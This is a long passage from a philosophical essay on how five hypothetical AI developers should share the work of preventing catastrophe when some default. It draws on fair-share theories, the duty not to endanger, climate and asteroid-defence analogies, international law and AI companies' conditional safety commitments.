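The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that people don't have to make up for what others fail to give. He was replying to Singer, who thinks that a person must give more when others give nothing. According to *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, Cohen agreed that people have a duty not to let others die, and that they could prevent deaths by giving until they were nearly poor themselves. But he denied that everyone who fails to prevent a death lets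 someone die. He thought that donors who have given their fair share aren't responsible for deaths caused by others giving too little.

Pomona College's handout *Cohen on responsibility* (2013) breaks Cohen's reasoning into steps. Some relations are transitive, meaning they carry over along a chain. If 9 is greater than 5 and 5 is greater than 2, then 9 is greater than 2. Being a parent isn't transitive, because a parent's parent is a grandparent. Cohen thought that letting something happen isn't transitive either. If Grace lets Henry let Ivan starve, it doesn't follow that Grace lets Ivan starve. He concluded that people aren't responsible for making up for others.

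This doesn't follow, but Grace may still have let Ivan starve. If she had food to spare and knew that Henry would give none, she could have fed Ivan herself. She could be responsible for not doing so without being responsible for Henry's failure to give. Cohen therefore needs a further reason to think that Grace owes Ivan only her fair share.

Liam Murphy offered a version of this view in a book published in 2000. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that he distinguishes the duty not to harm people from the duty to help them. Each person individually has a duty not to harm, but the duty to help belongs to the group of everyone able to help, and each member owes only a fair share of what the group must do. Murphy therefore thinks that a duty to help cannot require a greater sacrifice from an actor when some people fail to do their share than it would if everyone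 did theirs.

Murphy's condition limits only how much each developer can be required to sacrifice. If one of the five developers defaults, the other four might have to change what they do, for instance by moving staff from testing to security, as long as they sacrifice no more than they would have without the default. If a government paid for their extra units, the condition wouldn't rule out a duty to supply them.

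Murphy's objection is that a developer shouldn't have to take on a burden that belongs to someone else, so it applies even if the developer could easily manage 25 units. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) argues that this kind of appeal to fairness doesn't help people who think that morality demands too much. One reason to doubt that it helps is that Murphy's condition offers no protection when the fair share is itself ruinous. If preventing a catastrophe took 1,000 units, each of the five developers would owe 200 under full compliance, and the condition would allow that demand.

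Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that Murphy has to choose a moment at which to count the possible helpers before he can calculate their shares. If one adult reaches a pond full of drowning children at 10.05 and another arrives twenty seconds later, any choice of moment looks arbitrary. They think it more natural to divide the work again whenever someone arrives or leaves. If one of the five developers refuses, the other four would then each owe a quarter of the 100 units instead of a fifth.

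Their other objection comes from the philosopher Victor Tadros. Ten adults are standing by a pond where ten children are drowning, and one adult saves all ten with no noticeable effort. If shares never change, each of the other nine still has a duty to save one child, though no children remain in the water. If those duties disappear, then what a person owes depends on what others have done.

This is a good objection to a fixed share, but Murphy's condition sets only a maximum, so an actor's duty could shrink when others do more without growing when they do less. Murphy would still have to explain why duties should respond to other people's conduct in only one direction, and he would have to say that fairness matters more than the rescue.

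Miller argues that once countries have agreed on fair targets, a country that meets its own can say that it does no wrong by its remaining emissions, and that the harm comes from the excess emissions of countries that missed theirs. Those countries could have acted differently, so they remain responsible for what they failed to do. He thinks it would be unfair to pass their burden to countries that complied, and he shares Cohen's worry that doing so would encourage others to default.

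He also denies that compliers may do less than their share. Suppose they only had to match the average. If one developer supplies nothing and four supply 20 units each, the average is 16. If the four then drop to 16, the average falls to 12.8, and if they keep matching it, they eventually supply almost nothing. A country that falls short of a fair target also contributes to the harm, and other countries' failure to meet their targets doesn't excuse that.

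His critics can accept that responsibility stays with the defaulter. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that people ordinarily help the victims of wrongdoing even though someone else is to blame. If five patients have rabies because a criminal set a sick dog on them, and five others caught it from a dog they met by chance, a hospital should give all ten an equal chance of treatment, because the criminal's guilt is no reason to treat his victims less urgently.

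The philosopher Anja Karnein has developed this reply in the most detail. She grants that covering someone else's shortfall can be unfair and that the defaulter remains responsible for it. But she separates what an actor owes the people in danger from its relationship with the others who share the duty. The four compliant developers may have a serious grievance against the fifth, but the public isn't involved in that dispute and still needs protection.

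Zofia Stemplowska defends a duty to cover when people are in dire need and an actor can help without an unreasonable burden. The duty doesn't apply in many everyday cases. Someone who has washed her own dishes doesn't have to wash her colleagues', since nothing terrible will happen if the dishes stay in the sink. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think that unfairness is unlikely to cancel a duty to help when the need is grave enough and the burden light enough to create one.

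Karnein and Stemplowska seem to have the stronger argument. A defender of fair shares could reply that people in danger can claim only a fair share of help from each actor. But then a drowning child could claim a full rescue from a lone passer-by, and only a tenth of a rescue from him if nine strangers who refused to help were also there. It is hard to see why the presence of people who refuse to help should reduce what she can claim from him.

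### What the five developers would owe

In the original case, each of the five developers has a fair share of 20 units. We can also assume that nobody can reasonably ask any one of them to supply more than 40. If d of them default, each of the others would have to supply 100 ÷ (5 − d) units to reach the full 100.

| Developers that default | Needed from each of the others | Total if the others stop at 20 each | Total if they cover, up to 40 each |
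|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 25 | 80 | 100 |
| Two | 33.3 | 60 | 100 |
| Three | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Four | 100 | 20 | 40 |

The first default adds 5 units to each remaining developer's burden, the second adds 8.3, and the third would add 16.7. But the ceiling limits what can be asked of the two developers left after three defaults, so 20 units remain undone even if both do everything required of them.

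Cohen would require 20 units from each compliant developer in every row. Murphy would too, provided that the units burden the developer no more than they would under full compliance. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, reads him as applying this limit even when children are drowning, but Kugelberg and Stemplowska say that he allows exceptions in some special emergencies, though not in recurring ones.

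Miller would also say that justice requires only 20 units. But he recognises humanitarian reasons to do more, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska report that he thinks people have a humanitarian obligation to rescue children whom others leave to drown. So on his view, a developer that stops at 20 when one rival defaults wouldn't be unjust, though it might lack humanity.

Stemplowska would require 25 units after one default and 33.3 after two, since both are below the ceiling. After three defaults she would require 40, if 80 units in total still make people safer. Karnein would also require compliers to cover in many such cases, and doesn't think the unfairness to them reduces what they owe. Keith Horton, whose view Finley summarises, takes a position in between. He thinks the objection to covering gets stronger as the amount increases, and that past some point it counts against the duty along with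 the burden itself. He might accept 25 units and reject 40, even if a developer could bear 40 had nobody defaulted.

Finley holds that compliers must cover at least some of the shortfall but doesn't try to settle how much. He agrees with Karnein that unfairness doesn't reduce the duty, so only the size of the sacrifice could stop the duty from rising to 33.3 or 40.

For someone who cares only about consequences, covering for developers that don't contribute can be an inefficient way to reach 100 units, because a heavy burden on a few may be worse than a light burden on many. If the burden on a developer grows with the square of the units it supplies, five developers at 20 units bear a total burden of 2,000, four at 25 bear 2,500, and three at 33.3 bear about 3,333. The extra burden would be a reason not to cover only if it outweighed the danger that the last units remove, which is unlikely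 when the danger is a catastrophe.

Finley imagines three drowning children and two rescuers, one of whom can save two children as easily as the other can save one. The stronger swimmer does nothing, the weaker one saves two with tremendous effort, and the third child drowns. Only the stronger swimmer has wronged that child. Similarly, if three developers default and the other two reach their limit at 40 units each, only the defaulters are to blame for the missing 20.

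But if the weaker swimmer had saved only one child when she could have saved two, Finley thinks both adults would have wronged both children who drowned. Likewise, a developer that could cover a shortfall and refuses can be to blame without making the original defaulter any less so.

For the same reason, Finley rejects the suggestion that a duty to cover excuses defaulters. The suggestion confuses two meanings of "expect", which can mean predicting that someone will do something or holding that they ought to. If the other developers predict that a reckless rival will supply nothing, that changes what they have to do, but the rival still owes 20 units.

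### What defaulters owe to those who cover for them

Finley agrees with the defenders of fair shares that it is unfair to have to cover for others, but he blames the people who default, not the principle that tells others to cover for them. Suppose two adults could easily save one drowning child each. One sees that the other can just manage to save both, and does nothing, so the other saves both children. The idle adult has still failed in a duty to a child, and has also wronged the other adult by making her do his work. Similarly, if one AI developer defaults and four others cover for it, the defaulter wrongs both those four and the public, even if no catastrophe follows.

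Italy made a complaint of this kind after a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank near Lampedusa in 2013 and more than 300 people died. It began a naval rescue programme, which Finley credits with saving some 200,000 people in the year it ran. Italy acted on its duty to rescue people, but it insisted that leaving the work to Italy alone was unfair, and because of the cost it asked the rest of the European Union for help. Critics faulted the European operation that replaced the programme for concentrating on border control, and thousands of people continued to die or go missing each year. The case suggests that an actor might not go on covering for others indefinitely.

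Defaulters sometimes claim that their refusal made no difference. In another of Finley's examples, six children are drowning, and each of three adults could save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three, while Smith and Jones save nobody. Jones says that Smith was never going to help, so the rescuer would still have had to save three even if Jones had helped. She concludes that she added nothing to his burden, and Smith can make the same argument by pointing to Jones's refusal.

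If four of five developers default, each of the four could make the excuse that joining the fifth would not have lightened the fifth's load. The fifth supplies 40 units, the most that anyone can ask of it. If one of the four had joined it, the two would have had to supply 50 units each, so both would have stopped at 40.

Finley answers with an analogy to voting from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. When a candidate wins by a landslide, no single vote decides the result, but everyone who voted for her helped to elect her. Likewise, Smith and Jones both contributed to the extra burden. Jones is to blame for her contribution because she had a fair opportunity to do her part and didn't take it. A developer that kept training only because its government forced it to might have at least a partial excuse.

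An actor can also do its share somewhere else. Suppose France could help either Italy or Bulgaria rescue migrants, and both efforts are equally valuable. Finley thinks that if France does its full share in Bulgaria, Italy no longer has a complaint against it, even though Italy's burden is as heavy as before. A developer that turned down a joint delay but spent as much on an equally effective precaution would also have done its share, though its rivals might reasonably ask for proof that the precaution was as effective.

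Finley doesn't calculate what defaulters should pay, but he is inclined to agree with Karnein that the unfairness matters in deciding what compensation they owe. In the example, an obvious starting point is the cost of the share each defaulter failed to supply. If one defaults, the other four supply five extra units each, and the defaulter owes them the cost of those 20 units. If two default, the other three supply 13.3 extra units each, or 40 in all, so each defaulter owes the cost of 20.

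If three developers default, they leave 60 units undone, and the other two can cover only 40 of them. The defaulters owe those two the cost of the 40 units. They owe the remaining 20 to the people still in danger, as precautions rather than money if there is still time.

Repaying these costs might not undo the unfairness. A defaulter can win customers from compliant developers while they delay their models, and could still be better off after repaying the full cost of the extra precautions. Kugelberg and Stemplowska also caution that even when we know who defaulted, pursuing them for compensation may not be best in the circumstances. Compensation will be impossible if the shortfall leads to human extinction.

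### When a shortfall wastes the whole effort

The fair-share view is most plausible when a need is ongoing and each contribution reduces it a little. If four donors give their shares to famine relief and a fifth gives nothing, about four-fifths of the hungry still eat, and the charity can look for another donor next month. But suppose 100 units of precaution would prevent an AI catastrophe and 99 would achieve nothing. If four developers supply their shares of 20 units each and a fifth supplies nothing, the four make four-fifths of the total sacrifice without preventing the catastrophe.

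A defender of fair shares could say that the four still owe 20 units each, but this would require them to make a sacrifice that helps nobody. The defender could instead say that they owe nothing, since their precautions would be pointless. But then one developer's refusal would release the others from their duty, even though they could prevent the catastrophe by supplying five more units each. Both answers are hard to accept, and the simplest way to avoid them is to say that each of the four owes 25.

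Miller makes an exception for cases rather like this. If the world were fast approaching a tipping point, and only quick further cuts in emissions could avert an environmental disaster, he thinks the consequences might outweigh fairness between countries. He still thinks nobody could criticise a country for stopping at its fair share the way they could criticise one that did less. His exception would apply to AI only if the catastrophe were close, which experts dispute. If it did apply, his practical advice might differ little from Stemplowska's.

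Murphy's possible exception for emergencies is harder to apply. A single AI catastrophe would clearly be an emergency, but developers have to take precautions again with every new generation of models. If the same developer defaulted every year for ten years, the other four would supply 50 extra units each. That resembles the endless demands of famine relief, and the complaint about unfairness becomes stronger each time. Still, this year's shortfall is just as dangerous even if the four covered for their rival last year.

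Nobody knows how much precaution it would take to prevent an AI catastrophe, and this uncertainty helps the fair-share view a little. Suppose that a catastrophe is certain without enough precaution, and that the amount needed is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 100. Each unit then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If four developers supply 20 units each, they cut the chance to 20%, so their sacrifice is far from pointless. But they could remove the remaining 20% by supplying another five units each.

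All of this assumes that one developer can supply the units that another withheld. Finley describes a case in which that is impossible. A poisoned man needs an antidote with two ingredients, and neither works alone. Jones has one, and Smith has the other but refuses to give it up because he likes its colour. Jones can't cover for Smith, however much she is willing to sacrifice, and she isn't responsible when the man dies. But if neither was willing to help, Finley thinks that both are responsible, even though neither could have saved the man alone. Jones owes an offer of her ingredient and an attempt to persuade Smith.

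The figure of 25 units therefore makes sense only if one developer's precautions could replace another's, as one developer's money could. If each developer must take precautions that no other developer can take, four of them can't make up for the fifth by doing more of their own. The four would still have to be ready to do their part, and to press the fifth to do its part.

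## The view that those who create the danger must prevent it

Both views so far treat preventing a catastrophe as a task for everyone able to help, but disagree about how much each must do. Under both, who caused the danger matters only as one possible basis for dividing the work. This is reasonable if nobody caused the danger, but less reasonable for AI, because identifiable companies choose to build the systems that might cause the catastrophe.

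### An asteroid that nobody sent

In December 2024 astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 and at first gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They no longer consider it a threat, but the scare showed how little governments had settled about who would have to stop it. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin explain in *Enabling planetary defense* that two groups endorsed by the United Nations responded. The International Asteroid Warning Network handles detection, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group studies how to stop an impact. Neither includes every country, and nobody can enforce their recommendations.

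Some countries could probably do something about a dangerous asteroid. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and Russia and South Korea also have relevant capabilities. But no state has a clear mandate to act, and according to the planning group's workplan, no country seems willing to take on the responsibility. Nikola Schmidt, a researcher in Prague, has proposed a "Responsibility to Defend Earth" to fill this gap. According to the Institute of International Relations Prague's *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle*, he wants it to be the founding principle of a planetary defence system, since countries still don't agree on how to act or what to protect.

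Nobody sent the asteroid, so the main reason to give the task to one state rather than another is that it can do it. Kendal and colleagues consider whether able states are morally obliged to act for those that can't defend themselves. They also mention the opposite view, that being in an asteroid's path is just bad luck and helping is generous rather than required. Anyone who thinks a passer-by must save a drowning child will find this view hard to accept, at least when helping is easy.

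But a rescue attempt can itself cause harm. If a state does nothing about an asteroid heading for India, it has failed to help, but if it pushes the asteroid off course and onto Pakistan, it has helped to cause the deaths there. Space law reflects the same difference. No state is obliged to launch a mission, but a state that launches one is liable under a 1972 convention for damage its spacecraft causes on the ground, even if it wasn't at fault. Kendal and colleagues think it unclear whether the convention covers a failed deflection, but they worry that it discourages states from trying.

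Fear of causing harm is therefore a reason to do nothing about an asteroid, but it gives an AI developer a reason not to build a dangerous model, since holding back both avoids causing harm and lowers the risk.

### Rescuing people and endangering them

The duty to rescue requires people to help others out of a danger the rescuers didn't create, whereas the duty not to endanger requires people not to create the danger. A passer-by at a pond has a duty to rescue a child who has fallen in, and a duty not to push in a child who is standing on the edge.

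Most people think the duty not to endanger others is stricter than the duty to protect them from dangers someone else created, and that it can require a greater sacrifice. If a factory owner can stay in business only by poisoning a river, she must close the factory, even if that ruins her. Someone downstream may have to help clean up the river, but she needn't ruin herself to do it.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters in itself. In 1975 James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin to get an inheritance. A second man sets out to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning by accident and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first. But he could have saved the child with almost no effort, so the example doesn't show that he would have been obliged to save him if that had meant giving up everything he owned. The first man was obliged not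 to kill his cousin, however badly he needed the inheritance.

This difference changes what the five developers owe. In the earlier example, 40 units of precaution was the most anyone could reasonably ask of one developer. That limit makes sense for a rescue. But a developer whose own model needs 60 units to be safe enough to release must supply all 60 or not build the model. Since it can choose not to build, it can't easily complain that the duty is too demanding.

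The duty also doesn't shrink when others default. If four factories poison a river, the fifth still mustn't add its own poison, because refraining isn't its share of some common task. Murphy, who limits the duty to help to a fair share, likewise thinks that each person has the duty not to harm individually. So a developer whose rivals skip precautions must still take its own. (Whether it can excuse itself by saying that a rival would build the same model anyway is a separate question.)

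Suppose each of the five models needs 20 units to be safe, and one developer refuses to supply them. The other four fulfil their duty not to endanger by supplying 20 each. Any duty they have to do something about the fifth model is a duty to rescue, with the usual limits on how much it can demand. The result is similar to that of the fair-share view, except that the fifth developer's refusal counts as much worse, more like a driver's refusal to repair his brakes than a donor's failure to give enough to charity.

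Dangers don't always separate this neatly. Imagine a river that can safely absorb five barrels of waste a day, with five factories that each dump one. If one factory starts to dump five, anything the others add does harm, so they may have to stop dumping. Similarly, an AI model that helps hackers slightly might be safe to release while security teams can cope, but not after a reckless rival's model has overwhelmed them. The duty not to endanger others can therefore become more demanding when some neglect it, and those who comply can again complain that this is unfair.

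The same problem arises in climate policy. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, describes a proposal by the charity Oxfam to let every country emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide per person each year without penalty. If every country stayed within that limit, Oxfam argued, warming would stay below 2°C. But Page points out that emissions within the allowance have the same effect on the atmosphere as emissions above it. When some countries emit far more, even a modest emitter adds to the damage.

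### Taking risks with other people's lives

A developer could reply that everyone unavoidably imposes some risks on others. Even a careful driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, yet driving carefully isn't wrong. Developers also say they impose the risk to bring very large benefits, such as new medicines. The duty not to endanger must therefore forbid only some risks, and its defenders have to explain which.

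The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less passes this test. Cars put pedestrians at risk, but pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive too. The law limits how fast people can drive, and insurance pays many of the people drivers injure.

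Applying the test to AI means comparing what each person gains and loses. Imagine a model that would halve everyone's risk of dying from disease but carries a one-off 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the developer waits a year to take precautions, that chance falls to 1%. A sick adult has a 1% chance of dying from disease each year, and a healthy child has a 0.02% chance. The table gives the approximate effect on each person's chance of dying over the next ten years.

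| Developer's choice | Sick adult | Healthy child |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model now | 3 percentage points lower | 1.9 points higher |
| Wait a year, then build | 3.5 points lower | 0.9 points higher |
| Never build it | No change | No change |

The sick adult gains from the model, but gains more if the developer waits. A year's delay reduces the adult's protection from disease by half a percentage point, but reduces the risk from the catastrophe by a full point. The child loses over these ten years whether or not the developer waits, though a longer period might change that, since the child will also grow old and fall ill.

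These figures are invented, but they illustrate the limits of an appeal to benefits. Such an appeal can justify building a risky model with precautions, but not skipping a precaution that prevents more harm than the resulting delay causes, because even those who benefit most from the model would be better off with the precaution.

It also leaves a problem of fairness. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers as only moderately vulnerable. Developers collect much of the profit, and nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction.

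AI developers also expose people to risk without their consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would do her good. AI developers can't ask everyone for permission, and if they had to, a single person could stop all progress. Societies usually handle this through public institutions, which decide, for instance, whether a company may sell a new drug or open a nuclear power station. Frontier AI developers still mostly decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. Even a developer that has judged the risks and benefits correctly can therefore wrong people by making that decision for them.

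### Contributors, and models that nobody can recall

A frontier developer doesn't create the danger alone. Chip makers supply the hardware, investors supply the money, and customers make the business worthwhile. If every contributor had the same strict duty as the developer, someone who pays for a chatbot might be as much to blame as the company that trained it.

Part of the difficulty is tracing harm to its source. According to Page, holding someone responsible for an outcome normally requires an identifiable harm traceable to that person's conduct. With climate change, nobody can trace a single storm or flood to a particular emitter, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Investigators might trace an AI disaster to a particular model and company. But if developers cut corners because they all feared falling behind, it would be hard to work out how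 much each added to that pressure.

Chip makers can add that they don't decide what their customers build. One of the experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues similarly compared AI developers to knife manufacturers, whom nobody blames for stabbings. The comparison works better for a chip maker, whose products also run weather forecasts and hospital scanners. But even a shopkeeper shouldn't sell a knife to someone who has just threatened to stab a neighbour. A chip maker's duty likewise becomes stricter as it learns more about a customer's plans and becomes more able to prevent them.

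Investors are more closely involved if they can attach conditions to their money. They may also owe something because they profit. Page discusses the idea that countries shouldn't simply keep the benefits of past emissions that harmed others, even if they weren't at fault. He compares these benefits to interest on stolen property. Similarly, an investor who made $10 million from a model that wrongly endangered the public might owe up to that amount to help make people safe. An ordinary customer contributes and gains so little that any such duty is slight.

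The developer's own duty also changes once it can no longer undo what it did. If it publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and the developer has no duty to get the copies back because it can't. But it must still warn people, help them defend themselves and pay for some of the protection, and it should bear a heavier burden than a bystander who could do the same. Its strictest duty applied before the release, when it could still have withheld the weights.

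It can also be unclear whether whoever created the danger still exists. Page notes that many states' borders and governments have changed since they began burning coal, and companies merge or break up much more often.

### Who owes the remainder

Caney would have the wealthy bear the part of the burden that no polluter can, which he calls the Remainder. Page objects that Caney doesn't explain why contribution should come before ability. One reason is that people who create a danger have a stricter duty to deal with it than people who could only come to the rescue. Those who create it should therefore act first, and others should step in when they can't or won't.

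Page uses the ability-to-pay principle to excuse states that are too poor to bear any burden, the contribution principle to set the other states' shares, and the benefit principle to adjust those shares up or down. He suggests that one way to do this could be to exempt 58 of the poorest states, home to about 980 million people.

An exemption of this kind would suit poor countries threatened by AI, but not struggling AI companies, because a country has to feed its citizens and a company has no basic needs of its own. Developer A from the earlier example had created the most danger but had little money left. If it can't afford the 40 units it owes for its contribution to the danger, it can at least stop building the models that create it. Others should be responsible only for the danger from models it has already released.

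It is harder to say what duty able states have if they created none of the danger. A rich country with no frontier developer has endangered nobody, so the duty not to endanger others would not by itself require it to act. But for that country, an AI that someone else has released is much like an asteroid. The country didn't cause the danger, it may be able to help, and people will die if nobody does. It therefore owes a rescue, within the limits on what rescuers can be required to do, and can later ask the creators to repay what it spent.

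So the view must be combined with the principle that those able to prevent a catastrophe have a duty to do so. Alone, the view explains well who must act first and who must sacrifice the most, but it can't explain why anyone else must act when the creators fail.

### Whom experts hold responsible, and what companies admit

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' median rating of the developers' responsibility was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, while their median rating for members of the public affected by AI was usually 2 or 3.

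Each rating combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings don't show whether the experts were thinking about who creates the danger or who can prevent it. The paper also uses "causal influence" in two ways. Its introduction describes an actor who allows a harm by failing to act, but the definition given for the ratings concerns how far an actor causes or contributes to the harm. A reckless company fits both descriptions, but a government that fails to stop it may fit only the first.

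General-purpose developers both create the danger and have the most direct control over it, so their high rating fits either view. Governments create much less of it, so their high rating fits the ability view better. The companies that provide computing power and data usually don't build the dangerous model, so their comparatively low rating fits the creator view. The experts may have combined both ideas. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreements about responsibility largely normative because they depend partly on how much weight people give to close and distant causes, so more data wouldn't resolve them.

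They also warn that when many actors share a responsibility, nobody may take it up. They think developers and governments should keep primary responsibility, with others adding protection.

*Unmitigated?* compared these ratings with what companies say in public, using documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of those acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two that it might act against human goals. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger that competition will push developers to release unsafe systems.

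Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their own sector vulnerable to it. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point of vulnerability on a five-point scale raised the probability by 7.4 percentage points. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks they were most responsible for addressing. This suggests that they pay more attention to what AI might do to them than to what their AI might do to others, roughly the reverse of what the duty not to endanger requires.

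The sample left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they weren't publicly listed, so it provides little evidence about some of the most important developers. But even a company that quietly takes precautions normally has a duty to warn the people it exposes to a serious danger. Compulsory disclosure may also change what companies do. *Unmitigated?* cites research that found listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them report them.

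### The legal duty to prevent harm

International law contains a version of the duty not to endanger, though it applies to states rather than companies. Under articles on hazardous activities that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state must take "all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm", or at least minimise the risk. The articles cover activities that are otherwise legal, such as running a chemical plant near a border. Kendal and colleagues want the same principle to guide asteroid missions.

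The state has the duty because it controls the territory where the activity takes place and can regulate whoever carries it out, even if it didn't build the plant and doesn't own it. By the same reasoning, the United States would have to prevent its AI companies from seriously harming people abroad, even though the government didn't train their models. A country that hosts no such companies would have no comparable duty, even if it were rich.

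The standard is due diligence, meaning the effort one could reasonably expect of a state in that position. Whether a state meets it depends on the precautions it takes, not on whether harm occurs. Kendal and colleagues note that the obligation is continuous, so a state has to keep up with scientific standards, and that it applies even without scientific certainty. A government that licensed an AI model once and never checked what later versions could do could hardly claim to have been diligent.

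Applying the articles to AI isn't straightforward, because they cover harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Harm from an engineered pathogen that escapes from an AI company's laboratory would clearly count. It is less clear whether they cover harm from a model that persuades people to start a war, or from one that someone copies and misuses on another continent.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* instead derives a duty on states from the precautionary principle, which it argues is now a general principle of international law. It applies the principle through the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. It finds that current rules, including the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, don't directly address the danger of human extinction.

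Both steps are open to dispute. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, and some deny that it binds states in general. Human rights law mainly governs how a state treats people within its territory or under its power, so it gives the United States a fairly clear duty to protect Americans from an AI catastrophe but a less certain duty to protect people in Kenya, even though the catastrophe would kill them too.

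The International Court of Justice came closer to the problem of many contributors in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to greenhouse gas emissions, and that states must meet a stringent standard of diligence, which includes regulating private companies. This standard depends partly on a state's capabilities, so rich states must do more, but poor states must still do what they can. In law, then, a state's ability helps determine how much it must do, even when its duty comes from its control over a harmful activity.

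The court also held that a state can be responsible for its own breach even though many others contributed to the same harm. The opinion isn't binding, and it concerned the climate rather than AI. But if courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the United States couldn't excuse its failure to regulate its own developers by pointing to China's failure to regulate Chinese ones. China's failure also wouldn't by itself make the United States responsible for China's developers. The court affirmed that states have a duty to cooperate, so a government that regulated its own companies but refused to negotiate with other states might still breach that duty.

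## The view that no one need hold back alone

A developer can admit that its models endanger the public and still argue that holding them back would do no good, because its rivals would release theirs anyway. On this view, it has at most a duty to hold back if its rivals do, so it needn't go first, and it may stop holding back once they stop.

Unlike the earlier views, this one may excuse the other parties when one defaults. If one of the five developers refuses to supply its 20 units of precaution, Stemplowska would ask the other four for 25 units each, and Murphy would ask them for 20 each. A believer in conditional restraint might let all four supply nothing.

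This view is older than most of the companies. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that probably nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has similarly said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider deliberation that the world lacks.

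### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

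Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company explained that the promise had applied whatever other developers did, while the danger to society depends on all of them. If one developer paused and others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

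The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that every developer whose AI could dramatically speed up AI research make a strong case that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and publish reports that outsiders review. It says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

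Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, but only in certain circumstances. Version 3.0 defines these models as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
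| Competitors have or will soon have such models, and strong evidence shows that all of them can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors have or will soon have such models, and the evidence doesn't show this about all of them | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the most dangerous situation, with several companies close together and at least one of them possibly reckless. Anthropic may still pause then. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the promises don't cover. But Anthropic would keep its word even if it considered pausing and decided against it.

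Anthropic puts some limits on using its rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must explain how its precautions compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's.

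OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI updated it in April 2025 to say that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

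As written, this exception is narrower than Anthropic's. It requires that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse merely because it lacks strong evidence about a competitor. The condition about overall risk also means that OpenAI may relax a precaution only if a rival has already made it nearly useless. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause nevertheless drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on an internet forum, argued that the framework isn't much of a commitment even without the clause, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

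OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company still used the framework to classify Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains the loosest condition of the three. The company says that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them, and that whether it adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify what a rival would have to do, or fail to do, to release it from the protocols.

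These policies mix separate reasons for not holding back alone. A developer might think that its restraint would change nothing, that it would make things worse by letting a less careful company take the lead, or that it would be unfairly expensive. Each could be true while the others are false.

### "Someone else will build it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the first of these excuses in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but he says, correctly, that if he turns the job down, someone equally able will take it.

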